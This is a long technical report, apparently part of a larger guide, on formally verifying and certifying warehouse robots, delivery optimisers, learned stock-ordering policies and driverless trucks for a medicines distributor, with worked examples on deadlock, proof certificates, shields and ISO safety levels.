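The loader study also had to simplify the collision-avoidance algorithm because UPPAAL supports only whole numbers. It replaced the exact forces in the formula with a test of whether each force was large enough to move the loader one cell. UPPAAL verified this simpler algorithm, which may behave differently from the original in tight spaces.

Another remedy is to check parts of the system separately. A year later, Gu, Marinescu and colleagues, in *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed planning routes on a grid, where exhaustive checking is possible, and studying the vehicle's actual movement in a more realistic model. Gu (2020), in *Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the planning part into a tool and combined it with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to handle more vehicles.

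Checking each part separately can miss faults in how the parts interact. Suppose the distributor divides a warehouse into four zones around a loop and proves that no zone ever locks up as long as the next zone eventually makes room. If all four fill up at once, each waits for the next, and the loop stops. The four proofs are correct, but they don't rule this out because each assumes something that depends on the other zones.

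For 200 trucks, it may be better to prove an invariant than to search. If a truck must hold a reservation for every cell it stands on, and the reservation program never gives one cell to two trucks at the same time, then no two trucks can share a cell, however many there are. The limit on the insulin store's stock is also an invariant.

The distributor can prevent deadlock by numbering its aisles and letting a truck that already holds one request only aisles with higher numbers. The truck holding the highest-numbered aisle in use can be waiting only for an aisle with an even higher number, which no truck holds, so it can go ahead. Some truck can therefore always move, provided that none breaks down and each has a parking bay outside the aisles. This rule makes routes longer, because a truck must park before it can go back to a lower-numbered aisle.

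### Five robots crossing a map

Trinh and colleagues modelled a system closer to a warehouse than the wheel loader is. Five robots cross a 50 × 50-cell map on intersecting routes. Each scans for obstacles with a laser and stops when something ahead is too close. The team wrote the model in Timed Rebeca, a language in which each robot reacts to messages and keeps track of time, and wrote matching control code for ROS2, a widely used robot software framework. They checked that no two robots collide, that every robot reaches its destination and that the system never deadlocks.

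The robots in this model don't reserve space, so two of them can stop face to face and each wait for the other to move. After a set waiting time, a robot looks for free space behind it, picks one of the most open directions at random, backs off by a random number of steps and requests a new route. Randomness matters because two robots that always made the same choice could keep meeting. Backing off makes a lasting standoff less likely but, unlike aisle reservation, doesn't rule one out by design. The model therefore counts failed attempts to reroute and treats a robot with too many as possibly stuck.

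In three configurations that the team expected to work, the checker explored between 15,747 and 20,554 states and found no violation. All 15 simulations of the ROS2 code passed as well. The team also chose three configurations that they expected to be risky, and the checker found a collision in each:

| Time between scans | Speed limit from the scan rule | Robot speeds | Longest wait before rerouting | Simulations passed |
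|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ms | 0.91 m/s | all 0.9 m/s | 1.5 to 3 s | 2 of 5 |
| 100 ms | 1.275 m/s | all 0.5 m/s | all 1.5 s | 3 of 5 |
| 140 ms | 0.91 m/s | 0.6 to 1.0 m/s | 1.5 to 3 s | 0 of 5 |

The scan rule requires a robot to take more than twice the time between scans to cross a cell, so that it doesn't act on old information. In the middle row, all five robots drive at less than half the permitted speed and still collide. Trinh and colleagues suggest that small differences in speed and waiting time lower the risk because the robots stop repeating the same actions. If so, the collisions in that row are particularly relevant to a warehouse that buys 200 identical trucks.

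A search is worth doing even though the five simulations passed. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, five simulations would miss it 95% of the time, but the search will find it as long as the model contains it.

The successful checks show only that five robots cannot collide on a given map with given starting points, destinations and speeds. Fixing these meant the checker needed only some 20,000 states, although five robots on 2,500 cells have about 10¹⁷ placements. A different set of destinations needs a new check. The paper gives no run times, so it is hard to tell how many checks a warehouse could run each night.

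### Estimating instead of proving

*Statistical model checking* gives up on visiting every state. It runs the model many times with random choices and counts how often the property holds. If the runs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how misleading the count can be. The chance that the observed share differs from the true probability by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of runs. If we want that chance to be no greater than δ, we can solve for n:

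n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The numerator is ln 40 ≈ 3.689 and the denominator is 0.0002, so the distributor needs 18,445 runs, which take about five hours at one second each. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number only to 26,492, but reducing the error to 0.001 at 95% confidence requires 1.8 million runs, or about three weeks.

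The formula doesn't include the number of trucks, so the distributor needs no more runs for 200 trucks than for two, although each run takes longer. This makes the method attractive when an exhaustive search is infeasible.

The 2019 loader study used it for the more realistic model, with continuous movement, five fixed obstacles and three moving ones, one of which appeared at random. Based on 36 runs, Gu and colleagues reported with 95% confidence that the probability of avoiding a collision lay between 0.9026 and 1, which is the interval produced when all 36 runs succeed. Because this still allows a collision in almost one run in ten, the study demonstrates the method but does not establish that the loader is safe to work near.

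Even 18,445 perfect runs are too few to rule out rare collisions. If each run simulates one truck for one hour, the distributor's fleet could still have nearly 200 collisions a year, at 95% confidence.

The estimate also depends on how the simulator makes its random choices. In the one-lane aisle with the original rule, if a coin flip decides which truck goes first whenever both can move, the trucks deadlock in 75% of runs. If truck B instead goes first only one time in 100, they deadlock in about 3% of runs, and there is a one-in-three chance that 36 runs would show no deadlock. The exhaustive search finds the deadlock in both cases because it checks every possible order of moves, regardless of how likely each one is.

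The choice of these probabilities can be fairly arbitrary. The 2019 loader model used UPPAAL's default, which makes every delay within the permitted range equally likely. Real warehouse delays often have a common cause, such as an overloaded network at the start of a shift, that slows all the trucks at once. A statistical result is only an estimate of how the simulator behaves under the chosen probabilities, and it applies to the warehouse only as far as those probabilities match real conditions.

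### The trucks run the code, not the model

The distributor's engineers have proved that the aisle reservation works in a model where a truck is always in exactly one cell. A programmer then writes code that releases the reservation when the front of the truck enters the yard. The other truck gets permission to enter while the rear of the first truck and half a pallet are still in cell 3. The trucks collide even though the proof about the model is correct. The same could happen if the reservation server restarted and lost its record of which truck was in the aisle.

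This is the main weakness of the studies above. Trinh and colleagues wrote their ROS2 code by hand and used spot tests to check whether it matched the model. When they improved the routes in the code, they also had to change the model. They acknowledge that a clean result for the model only increases confidence in the real system. Their real system was a simulation on a virtual machine, so the 30 runs show that two pieces of software by the same team mostly agree, but not how a physical robot behaves with, for example, worn brakes on a wet floor.

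One response is to generate the code from the model instead of writing it by hand. Baouya, Chehida and colleagues (2023) did this with Robotnik, a company that makes warehouse robots, in *Deploying warehouse robots with confidence*. A central computer manages the robots' tasks. Robotnik supplied the requirements, such as that a robot that detects a cart should lift it and take it to the storage area. The engineers describe the system in BIP, a language for modelling systems as connected components, and test the requirements with statistical model checking. If the results are good enough, a tool generates Java code, which the engineers then run in a simulator. Otherwise, they redesign the model.

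Generating code from the model removes copying errors, but the model's guarantee is only statistical, and it carries over to the code only if the generator translates correctly. The generator also can't produce what the model leaves out. Trinh and colleagues describe Drona, a framework that turns checked models of drone swarms into ROS programs but assumes that each drone fits into one grid cell. Trinh's master's thesis, *Model-Based Development & Verification of ROS2 Robotic Applications Using Timed Rebeca* (2023), describes two earlier attempts to turn Rebeca models into ROS code. One used a robot system that was too simple, and the other had trouble with robot dimensions, smooth changes of speed and path-finding. A model detailed enough to generate the whole program would contain all of these, and state explosion would probably make it impossible to check.

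Another reply is *conformance testing*, which compares the behaviour of the finished system with the model. According to Trinh and colleagues, researchers using the robot modelling language RoboChart record what the program does and feed the record back into the model checker. The distributor could do this with its truck logs. A log that shows A in cell 2 while B is in cell 3 would contradict the proof, because none of the 16 states has both trucks in the aisle. Engineers can also test the model against the physical world. *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications* (Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues, 2023) compares the results of formal analysis with test runs of a real mobile robot.

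Monitors continue the comparison during operation. A monitor for the aisle would check the trucks' reported positions and stop both trucks as soon as two are inside. If two trucks drive towards each other at 1.5 metres a second each and report their positions every 0.2 seconds, the gap can shrink by 0.6 metres between reports, and the monitor must still leave them room to brake. According to Gu and colleagues, the most common problem with monitors is the extra load they put on the running system, and this load grows if trucks report more often.

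A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof. Dinh and Holvoet started with no assumptions, ran the checker, and used each counterexample to find a missing one until the property held. Some of the assumptions they found were quite demanding, such as that the link between the drone and its operator never fails completely. The distributor can use a list like this to decide what to monitor.

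Stopping the trucks prevents a collision, but it cannot resolve a deadlock, where they have already stopped. To detect a deadlock, the distributor needs a time limit, such as an alarm when a truck has held the aisle for more than two minutes. Somebody then has to drive one of the trucks out by hand, and the reservation program needs a rule for what happens to the reservation in the meantime.

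## Checking the answers of optimisers and learned policies

A van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. Choosing a good one takes a sophisticated optimiser, but a short program can check that the van visits every stop, arrives while each customer is open and never carries more than it can hold. The distributor can then use the route without trusting the optimiser that found it.

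Nobody can currently verify a large optimiser. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) write in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* that SCIP, their own open-source solver, is too complex to verify. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, cite documented cases in which even mature solvers returned answers that broke the constraints, or wrongly claimed that an answer was the best possible or that no answer existed.

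The short program catches a route that breaks the constraints, but it can't confirm that a route is the shortest or that no route meets every deadline, because those claims are about all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. For such claims, the solver has to supply a *proof certificate*, which is data that a small independent program can use to check the claim. Only that checker then needs to be proved correct. *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) describes this pairing of an untrusted solver with a verified checker, and notes that competitions for logic solvers have required certificates for claims of "no solution" since 2013.

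### Validating a plan

Some optimisers produce a sequence of actions, such as loading, driving and unloading. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects, which hold afterwards. A *plan validator* starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then checks whether the final state meets the goal.

Suppose the distributor's planner proposes to load batch 7 onto a lorry, drive to the hospital and deliver the batch. Delivery requires that the lorry is at the hospital, the batch is on the lorry and the temperature log is cleared. If the log is still awaiting assessment, the validator rejects the plan at the third step. The work of checking a plan depends on its length, not on how many alternatives the planner considered.

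The validator itself could have bugs, so Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a formally verified one for classical planning, where actions happen one after another and have known effects. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) covers plans whose actions take time and can overlap, which is closer to how a real loading bay works.

A validator can check a plan, but not a planner's claim that no plan exists. If a bug hides a workable route, the distributor may be told that its vaccines cannot reach the hospital within 96 hours, and destroy them without anyone noticing the error. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, developed certificates that let a third party check that a planning task has no solution, or that a plan is optimal. They modified A*, a standard search algorithm, to produce the optimality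 certificates, and report a modest overhead.

### Proving that a delivery plan is the cheapest

Depot A has 30 units and depot B has 20. Shops X and Y need 25 each. Sending one unit costs:

| | To shop X | To shop Y |
|---|---|---|
| From depot A | £2 | £4 |
| From depot B | £3 | £1 |

An optimiser proposes to send 25 units from A to X, 5 from A to Y and 20 from B to Y. This costs 25 × 2 + 5 × 4 + 20 × 1 = £90. A simple check confirms that the plan uses the available stock and meets both demands, but it does not rule out a cheaper plan.

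The optimiser also supplies four numbers, known as dual prices: uA = 0, uB = −3, vX = 2 and vY = 4. The checker confirms that, on each route, the depot's price plus the shop's price is no more than the cost of sending one unit:

- A to X: 0 + 2 = 2, and the cost is 2.
- A to Y: 0 + 4 = 4, and the cost is 4.
- B to X: −3 + 2 = −1, and the cost is 3.
- B to Y: −3 + 4 = 1, and the cost is 1.

Now consider any plan that meets the demands. Every unit it sends costs at least the sum of the two prices on its route. The plan must send 30 units from A, 20 from B and 25 to each shop, so it costs at least

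30 × 0 + 20 × (−3) + 25 × 2 + 25 × 4 = 90

No plan can cost less than £90. The proposed plan costs £90, so it is optimal. The checker proved this with four comparisons and a sum, without enumerating alternative plans.

How the optimiser found the prices doesn't matter, and even poor prices can still limit how far the plan is from the cheapest one. With prices of 0 for both depots, 2 for X and 1 for Y, all four comparisons still hold and the total is £75, so the plan costs at most £15 more than the cheapest.

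But suppose a clerk entered the demand incorrectly, and X really needs 30 units and Y only 20. The certificate still passes, because the proof is correct for the problem the clerk entered, but X receives five units too few and Y five too many. The right plan sends 30 units from A to X and 20 from B to Y, and costs £80. The same four prices prove that this plan is optimal, since demand appears only in the final sum.

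*A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) acknowledges the same limit in a study of a mathematical problem, where a certificate covers only the problem written in its own file. The study added a separate checker for the input. A distributor can't do this so easily, because its demand figures come from forecasts and telephone calls. It can compare each figure with past orders, which would catch 250 typed instead of 25 but probably not 25 instead of 30. (Translation is another source of error when a language model writes or rewrites the optimisation problem, and *RPX* (2026) offers certificates for rewritten problems.)

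### Certificates from working solvers

Prices alone often cannot prove that an answer is optimal when it has to be a whole number. If each van carries 20 units, delivering 50 units takes three vans, but no set of prices can prove that more than 2.5 are needed.

VIPR is a certificate format for such problems. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) tested it on 107 problems, and SCIP can now write it. A VIPR file contains the problem, the best solution and a list of steps that prove no better one exists. According to Hojny and colleagues, these steps use only three kinds of argument:

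- *Combining constraints.* The checker multiplies known inequalities by non-negative numbers and adds them, as in the argument with prices.
- *Rounding.* If the number of vans is at least 2.5 and must be whole, it is at least 3.
- *Splitting into cases.* If every plan costs at least £410 when the refrigerated van goes out, and at least £425 when it stays in, then every plan costs at least £410.

Ordinary solvers calculate with rounded decimals and allow small errors. SCIP's exact mode, new in version 10, guarantees results free of rounding errors. Hojny and colleagues tested it on a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit. Of the 350 runs that at least one setting finished, the exact mode finished 161 and the default mode 342. The exact mode took about 11 times as long on average, though Hojny and colleagues warn that this factor varies widely between problems. At the average, a nightly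 plan that normally takes six minutes might take about an hour.

The certificate also doesn't cover *presolving*, in which the solver simplifies the problem before the main search. For problems with only yes-or-no variables, a different format, VeriPB, can cover this step. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) used it to log the simplifications, which increased the running time by less than 6%.

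VeriPB suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether van 3 visits shop X. VeriPB fills in the missing details of a proof, then a formally verified program called CakePB checks the result. Koops and colleagues report verified conclusions within 20 times the solving time, which they consider practical. Checking proofs usually takes more time than writing them. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), writing the proofs added 10.7% to the typical running time, but checking them typically took almost six times as long as solving. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) found that writing proofs typically added 19% to the running time, but a tenth of the problems took more than four times as long. It describes the checking as too slow for practical use.

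Proof logging can be worth the effort. In the hitting-set study, it found that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had wrongly reported optimality nine times on four problems. It also found four wrong results from SCIP's exact mode, which uses exact arithmetic but can still contain programming errors.

Certificates can be very large. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) divided one hard mathematical problem into 38 parts and produced VIPR certificates totalling 14 gigabytes. Producing them roughly doubled the solving time, to about 11.5 hours, and checking them took 33 minutes. An earlier team had estimated that a certificate for the undivided problem would exceed a terabyte. The new certificates cover the 38 parts but not the step that divided the problem.

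### What a routing "certificate" may mean

Vehicle routing is closer to the distributor's problem, but "certificate" can mean something weaker there. *KAYROS* (Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver for delivery routes whose travel times change during the day. A separate checker recalculates the cost of every route the solver publishes. The team also published 704 optimality certificates for 2,072 test problems.

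A technical report on the same solver, *KAYROS* (2026), explains that each certificate records four runs that reached the same solution and completed the required search. To check the claim, a third party has to run the solver again, and an error common to all four runs would go unnoticed. Rascoussier and colleagues acknowledge this, describe the certificates as retractable, and have already withdrawn some. Buyers of routing software that comes with certificates should ask whether an independent program can check them.

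Even checking that a route is feasible depends on the data. When Rascoussier and colleagues recalculated the distances in one benchmark at full precision, 11 of its 146 best published solutions became infeasible. For example, if a van is due to arrive exactly when a customer closes, a slightly longer distance can make it late by a fraction of a second. The delay wouldn't matter to a driver, but a strict checker has to reject the route. The distributor could avoid this by planning to arrive five minutes early.

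The distributor probably doesn't need a proof of optimality for most of its delivery plans, because a route that costs 1% more than the optimum harms no patient. Missing a delivery window might, so I would check every plan for feasibility and reserve full certificates for claims that lead to drastic action, such as "no route can save this shipment".

### A learned policy that orders platelets

A learned policy needs a different kind of check, one that covers its behaviour over many days, because an order may satisfy every rule today and still leave the store out of stock on Sunday.

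Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, did this for platelets, a blood product that lasts only about five days. The model represents a regional blood bank in the Netherlands and tracks the day of the week, the stock of each age and the order due the next morning. On weekdays, the policy can order up to 30 units, each standing for four real ones. Random demand then uses the oldest stock first. Gross trained a neural network to choose the orders, with a penalty for shortages five times as high as the penalty for waste. According to Gross, earlier researchers had tested learned ordering policies only in simulation.

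The COOL-MC tool searches the reachable states, as we did for the one-lane aisle. In each state, it runs the network to get the order and then follows every possible demand. The policy always places the same order in the same state, so the tool can ignore all other orders. It needed 5,209 states to calculate the risk of a stockout, compared with 1,684,220 in the full model. A probabilistic model checker then calculated the risks exactly for this model, so statistical model checking was unnecessary.

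The policy had a 2.9% chance of emptying the store within 200 steps, or 100 days at two steps a day. At the same rate, the risk over a year would be about 10%. In about half of these stockouts, stock never fell below five units before it reached zero, so there was no warning.

Gross also calculated the lowest risk any policy could achieve in the full model, which was about 3 in 10 billion. The learned policy's risk is nearly 100 million times higher. The comparison is a little unfair to the network, which also had to limit waste. Still, for a model this small, a blood bank should clearly calculate its orders rather than learn them. Gross argues that the method remains usable for models too large for the full calculation, which seems plausible, but the study doesn't test one. Counting individual units instead of groups of four would give about 3,500 times as many conceivable states.

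In the model, a stockout occurs only if the store is empty after the overnight delivery. Suppose the blood bank has 5 units, needs 9 and has 12 arriving the next morning. Four units of demand go unmet, but no stockout is recorded. The chance that a patient goes without platelets could therefore be higher than 2.9%.

### How large a network can anyone verify?

Gross's check in effect treats the network as a table with 5,209 entries. It doesn't show what the policy would order in any other state, and the blood bank might reach one if someone miscounts the stock or a hospital returns blood.

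In this small model, one could run the network on all 1.68 million states. That is impossible when the inputs are continuous, such as temperatures or lorry positions. A verifier must then analyse the network itself, for example to prove that it always sends a lorry to a cold store when the load is above 7°C.

The difficulty of verifying a network grows quickly with its size. In a common design, each neuron acts like an on-off switch. Gross's network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons each, which is small by current standards. If its neurons worked this way, they would have 2⁷⁶⁸, or about 10²³¹, possible patterns. Most could never occur, but the verifier must work out which ones can. Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, writes in its 2026 programme thesis that a direct proof about a neural network controlling a power grid may not be tractable. She favours certificates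 that are much easier to check than to find.

### A certificate for a risk

One such certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state of the system. It must satisfy three conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, the average of V after the next step is no higher than V now.

A *supermartingale* is a quantity that doesn't rise on average. If V meets these conditions, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V's initial value.

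V is like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best. A gambler who starts with £0.01 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £1. If the chance were higher, the average outcome would be more than £0.01, which is impossible in such a game.

Suppose a small cold store receives one pallet every morning. A hospital then takes two pallets with probability 1/3 and none otherwise, so each day the stock falls by one with probability 1/3 and rises by one with probability 2/3. The unsafe state is an empty store.

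Let V be (1/2)ˢ, where s is the number of pallets. V is never negative, and it equals 1 when the store is empty. With three pallets, V is 1/8. The next day, it is 1/16 with probability 2/3 or 1/4 with probability 1/3, and the average is

2/3 × 1/16 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/8

The same calculation works for any number of pallets. If the store starts with ten, the chance that it ever runs out is at most (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

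This store would need unlimited space, because it receives more than it sells. Suppose instead that it holds at most ten pallets and accepts no delivery when full. From ten pallets, stock either stays at ten or falls to eight, and V rises on average from 1/1024 to 2/1024, so the third condition fails. No certificate can give a useful limit on the chance of *ever* running out, because nine bad days in a row empty a full store, and such a run will eventually occur.

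V still gives an upper limit on the risk over a fixed period. It now rises by at most 1/1024 a day on average, so the chance of running out within 30 days, starting from a full store, is at most 1/1024 + 30/1024, or about 3%. The true risk is lower, because this calculation assumes the largest rise every day.

Nobody can guess a suitable V for a complicated policy, so the usual alternative, which *VeRecycle* (2025) describes, is to train a second neural network to act as the certificate. A verifier looks for states that break the conditions, and training continues with these counterexamples until the verifier finds none. The policy can then come from any source, but the verifier still has to prove that the conditions, which may involve both networks, hold in every state.

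### Replacing unsafe actions

A *shield* checks each action that a learned policy proposes and replaces any that could later lead to an unsafe state. This requires a world model. A rule that looks only at order size isn't enough, because ordering nothing can be dangerous.

Suppose a learned policy orders insulin for the distributor's cold store every evening. Tonight's order arrives on the third morning, and the next order, placed tomorrow evening, arrives on the fourth. Hospitals take at most 1,000 boxes a day. Tonight's stock position (boxes in the store plus boxes on order) must therefore be at least 3,000 boxes, to cover three days of demand, and at most 10,000, the capacity of the store.

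If the position is 2,500 and the policy proposes to order nothing, the shield changes the order to 500. The store still has more than two days of stock, but waiting until tomorrow could be too late. If the policy proposes 2,000, the shield leaves the order alone. The shield doesn't depend on how the policy reached its decision, so the size of the neural network doesn't matter.

Real demand rarely has a firm upper limit, so some shields instead limit the probability of harm. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies such a limit during training and reports better results than other safe learning methods. *ProSh* (2025) chooses randomly between the policy's action and a backup action, with the odds set to keep the overall risk within a budget. If the policy's order carries a 5% risk, the backup carries 0.1% and the budget is 1%, the shield can use the policy's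 order at most 18% of the time. Because the choice is random, the same stock on the same day can lead to different orders, which an auditor may find odd.

ProSh estimates these risks with a learned component called a critic. If the critic is wrong, the guarantee weakens, and the risk can exceed its budget by up to γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's error and γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99 and an error of only 0.001, the excess could be 0.099. If a stockout counts as 1, that is about ten times the risk budget in the example.

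### Switching to a simple controller

Another option is to let a simpler program take over. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and proposes certifying their combined behaviour. For the insulin store, the backup could be the original program that orders 5,000 boxes whenever the position falls below 4,000. The monitor switches to it whenever the learned policy's order would leave the position below 3,000 or above 10,000. A proof then needs to cover the monitor and the backup, but not the neural network.

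The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm. A warehouse truck's backup can usually be simply to stop, but stopping a lorry full of vaccines in the sun makes things worse. In the earlier example of a failed refrigeration unit, the vaccines passed 8°C after 8.1 hours and the nearest cold store was six hours away. A learned dispatch policy could therefore keep control for about two hours at most before the lorry had to turn towards the cold store, and for less time if the roads might be slow.

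Shields and backups also usually rely on the same information as the learned policy. If the stock record shows 4,000 boxes but the shelves hold 400, the policy will not order more, and neither the monitor nor the backup will correct it.

### When demand changes

All these risk calculations depend on an assumed distribution of demand. Gross's model uses a Poisson distribution, which suits independent requests arriving at a steady average rate. It also excludes any daily demand above 20 units. Average demand on a Wednesday is 8 units, and the chance of needing 16 or more is about 0.8%. If half of all Wednesdays were quiet, with an average of 4, and half were busy, with an average of 12, the overall average would still be 8, but the chance of needing 16 or more would rise to almost 8%.

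Conditions can also change after the check. In the pallet example with unlimited space, suppose the hospital starts taking two pallets on 40% of days instead of on a third of days. The certificate no longer holds, because V now rises on average. Starting from ten pallets, the chance of ever running out increases from 0.1% to 1.7%.

Researchers are trying to relax these assumptions. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) works with models whose probabilities are unknown, but it certifies only that a system reaches its target with probability one. It leaves for future work any claim that the system also avoids danger along the way. *VeRecycle* is designed to recover guarantees from an existing certificate after the system changes, which may save some of the work of certifying it again.

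Retraining the policy also ends the guarantee, unless a shield or backup provides it. The 5,209 states in Gross's check are specific to one trained network, and a version retrained on new sales data may place different orders and reach different states. The distributor would have to repeat the check before using each new version.

The distributor can also monitor demand, but detecting a small change takes a long time. It would need about 320 days of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift from a third of days to 40%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

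## Certifying driverless trucks and freight vehicles

A driverless truck can follow a bad plan without hurting anyone, as long as it stops when somebody is in the way. Detecting the person and stopping the truck is a *safety function*, meaning a function of a machine whose failure raises the risk of injury. Certifying a warehouse truck mostly concerns such functions. The two most important international standards are ISO 3691-4, which sets safety requirements for driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 13849, which gives a method for showing that a safety function on almost any machine is reliable enough.

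Suppose the distributor wants to buy a new model of truck. Process Online divides the safety work for a single vehicle into five steps. The maker assesses the risks, chooses protective measures, defines the safety functions and their minimum reliability, and tests the result. The last step covers instructions, markings and commissioning, and the commissioning takes place in the distributor's warehouse.

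### Does the standard cover a cold store?

The maker assesses the truck's risks using a list of hazards in an annex to ISO 3691-4, but somebody should first check that the standard covers the place where the truck will work. The current edition (ISO, 2023) leaves out the additional hazards of public roads, areas open to untrained people, freezers and sites with specific hygiene requirements. The last two exclusions may well apply to a medicines distributor.

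TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a testing company's guide to the previous edition, gives 5°C as the lower limit of the normal indoor range. The distributor's vaccines must be kept at 2–8°C, so even in an ordinary cold store, a truck that works at 3°C needs an additional assessment. This might include checking whether the scanner's window mists over when the truck returns to a warm loading bay.

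### How reliable must the stop be?

The most obvious hazard is that the truck hits someone. Most industrial trucks of this kind carry one to eight tonnes at a top speed of 2–3 metres a second, according to *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (Howey, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026).

ISO 13849 grades safety functions from *performance level* a, the lowest, to e. An engineer chooses the required level by judging how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they can avoid the harm, as Certifico shows in a diagram. For a heavy truck among pedestrians, the injury could be serious and exposure is frequent, so the required level is d if people can sometimes step aside and e if they hardly ever can.

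Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The first two columns below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the third is those rates multiplied by the fleet's 1.2 million truck-hours a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 12 to 120 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 to 12 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 to 3.6 |
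| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.12 to 1.2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.012 to 0.12 |

ISO 3691-4 sets minimum levels for safety functions, so the truck maker doesn't have to argue about the three questions for every function. As the more specific standard, it takes precedence over the general one. The 2020 edition listed 27 safety functions. TÜV Rheinland reports that the edition required level d for detecting people and controlling the brakes, but only level b for the parking brake. It set no level for steering.

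### What "stop for a person" means

A performance level is meaningless until the safety function it applies to is defined. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1 (July 2023)*, from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that each safety function now needs a written definition that includes the triggering event, the reaction and the required performance level. For the distributor's truck, the trigger could be an object inside the scanner's detection field, and the reaction could be to brake to a standstill before any rigid part of the truck or load touches the object.

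The older European standard for driverless trucks, EN 1525, only required the person detector to generate a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck. A truck with worn brakes could meet that requirement and still hit someone. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before contact, so the maker has to assess the scanner, the logic and the brakes together.

But the requirement covers only a stationary person. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) quotes the 2020 edition's clause, which expressly excludes anyone who steps into the truck's path or moves towards it.

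Suppose the truck travels at 2 metres a second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It covers 1 metre before the brakes act and 2 metres while braking, so the detection field must reach more than 3 metres ahead. If a picker steps out from behind a rack 1 metre ahead, the truck reaches her just as the brakes begin to act, even though every part has worked as specified.

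At 1 metre a second, the same truck stops within 1 metre. The standard lets the truck change its detection field automatically with speed, direction and load size, which avoids needless stops in narrow aisles. The speed measurement therefore has to be reliable too. If the sensor reads 1 metre a second when the truck is travelling at 2, the truck selects the short field and can't stop in time. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* calls these clauses ambiguous and general, and notes that designers can interpret them differently. Two certified trucks may therefore behave quite differently around the same person.

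### Adding up the failures

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists what the ISO 13849 calculation takes into account:

- the *category*, which describes the architecture, such as whether a second channel can take over when one fails
- the mean time to dangerous failure of the components
- the *diagnostic coverage*, or the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect
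- *common causes*, which disable both channels at once

Suppose a single-channel stopping function has a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years, or 876,000 hours. Its dangerous failure rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which reaches only level c.

A second channel helps a great deal if the two fail independently and the tests find the first failure quickly. But if one failure in ten has a common cause, such as a fault in a shared power supply, these failures alone occur at 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which keeps the function at level d however good the tests are.

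The parts' dangerous failure rates also add up, because the truck fails to stop if any one part fails. If a scanner has 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a controller 10⁻⁷ and a brake control 8 × 10⁻⁷, each is within the range for level d, but their combined rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is level c. A distributor can therefore learn little about whether the truck will stop from the scanner's level d rating alone.

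In an extreme case of this, the humanoid robot study found that the external chain of detection, evaluation and reaction met the conditions for level e, but the robot's own reaction had no established failure rate and therefore no level. A wheeled truck is easier to certify because it can brake and stand still, while a legged robot may fall over if it loses power.

Engineers who find the standard's simplified estimates too crude can instead calculate failure rates with Markov models, using the newer technical report ISO/TR 13849-3 (ISO, 2026). These models represent the system as a set of states, such as "both channels working" and "one channel failed", with a fixed rate for each change of state.

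These figures do not include programming errors. A scanner program that ignores anyone crouching fails every time somebody crouches, and a mean time between component failures cannot describe that. For software, ISO 13849 sets requirements for how engineers write, review and test it, and a formal proof could be useful in that work.

### Why 1.2 failures a year does not mean 1.2 injuries

At level d, the fleet would have 0.12 to 1.2 dangerous failures a year of a given safety function, or between one every eight years and one every ten months. With several level d functions on each truck, the total is higher.

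A dangerous failure means the truck would not stop if it had to, but it hurts someone only if a person is in the way before anybody discovers the failure and doesn't move in time. Suppose each truck meets a person in its path once every 50 hours on average, and nine people in ten step aside when the truck doesn't stop. If the truck tests its detection at the start of every 16-hour day, a failure stays hidden for eight hours on average. The chance of meeting someone in that time is about 16%, so the fleet would have between 0.002 and 0.02 collisions a year from such failures.

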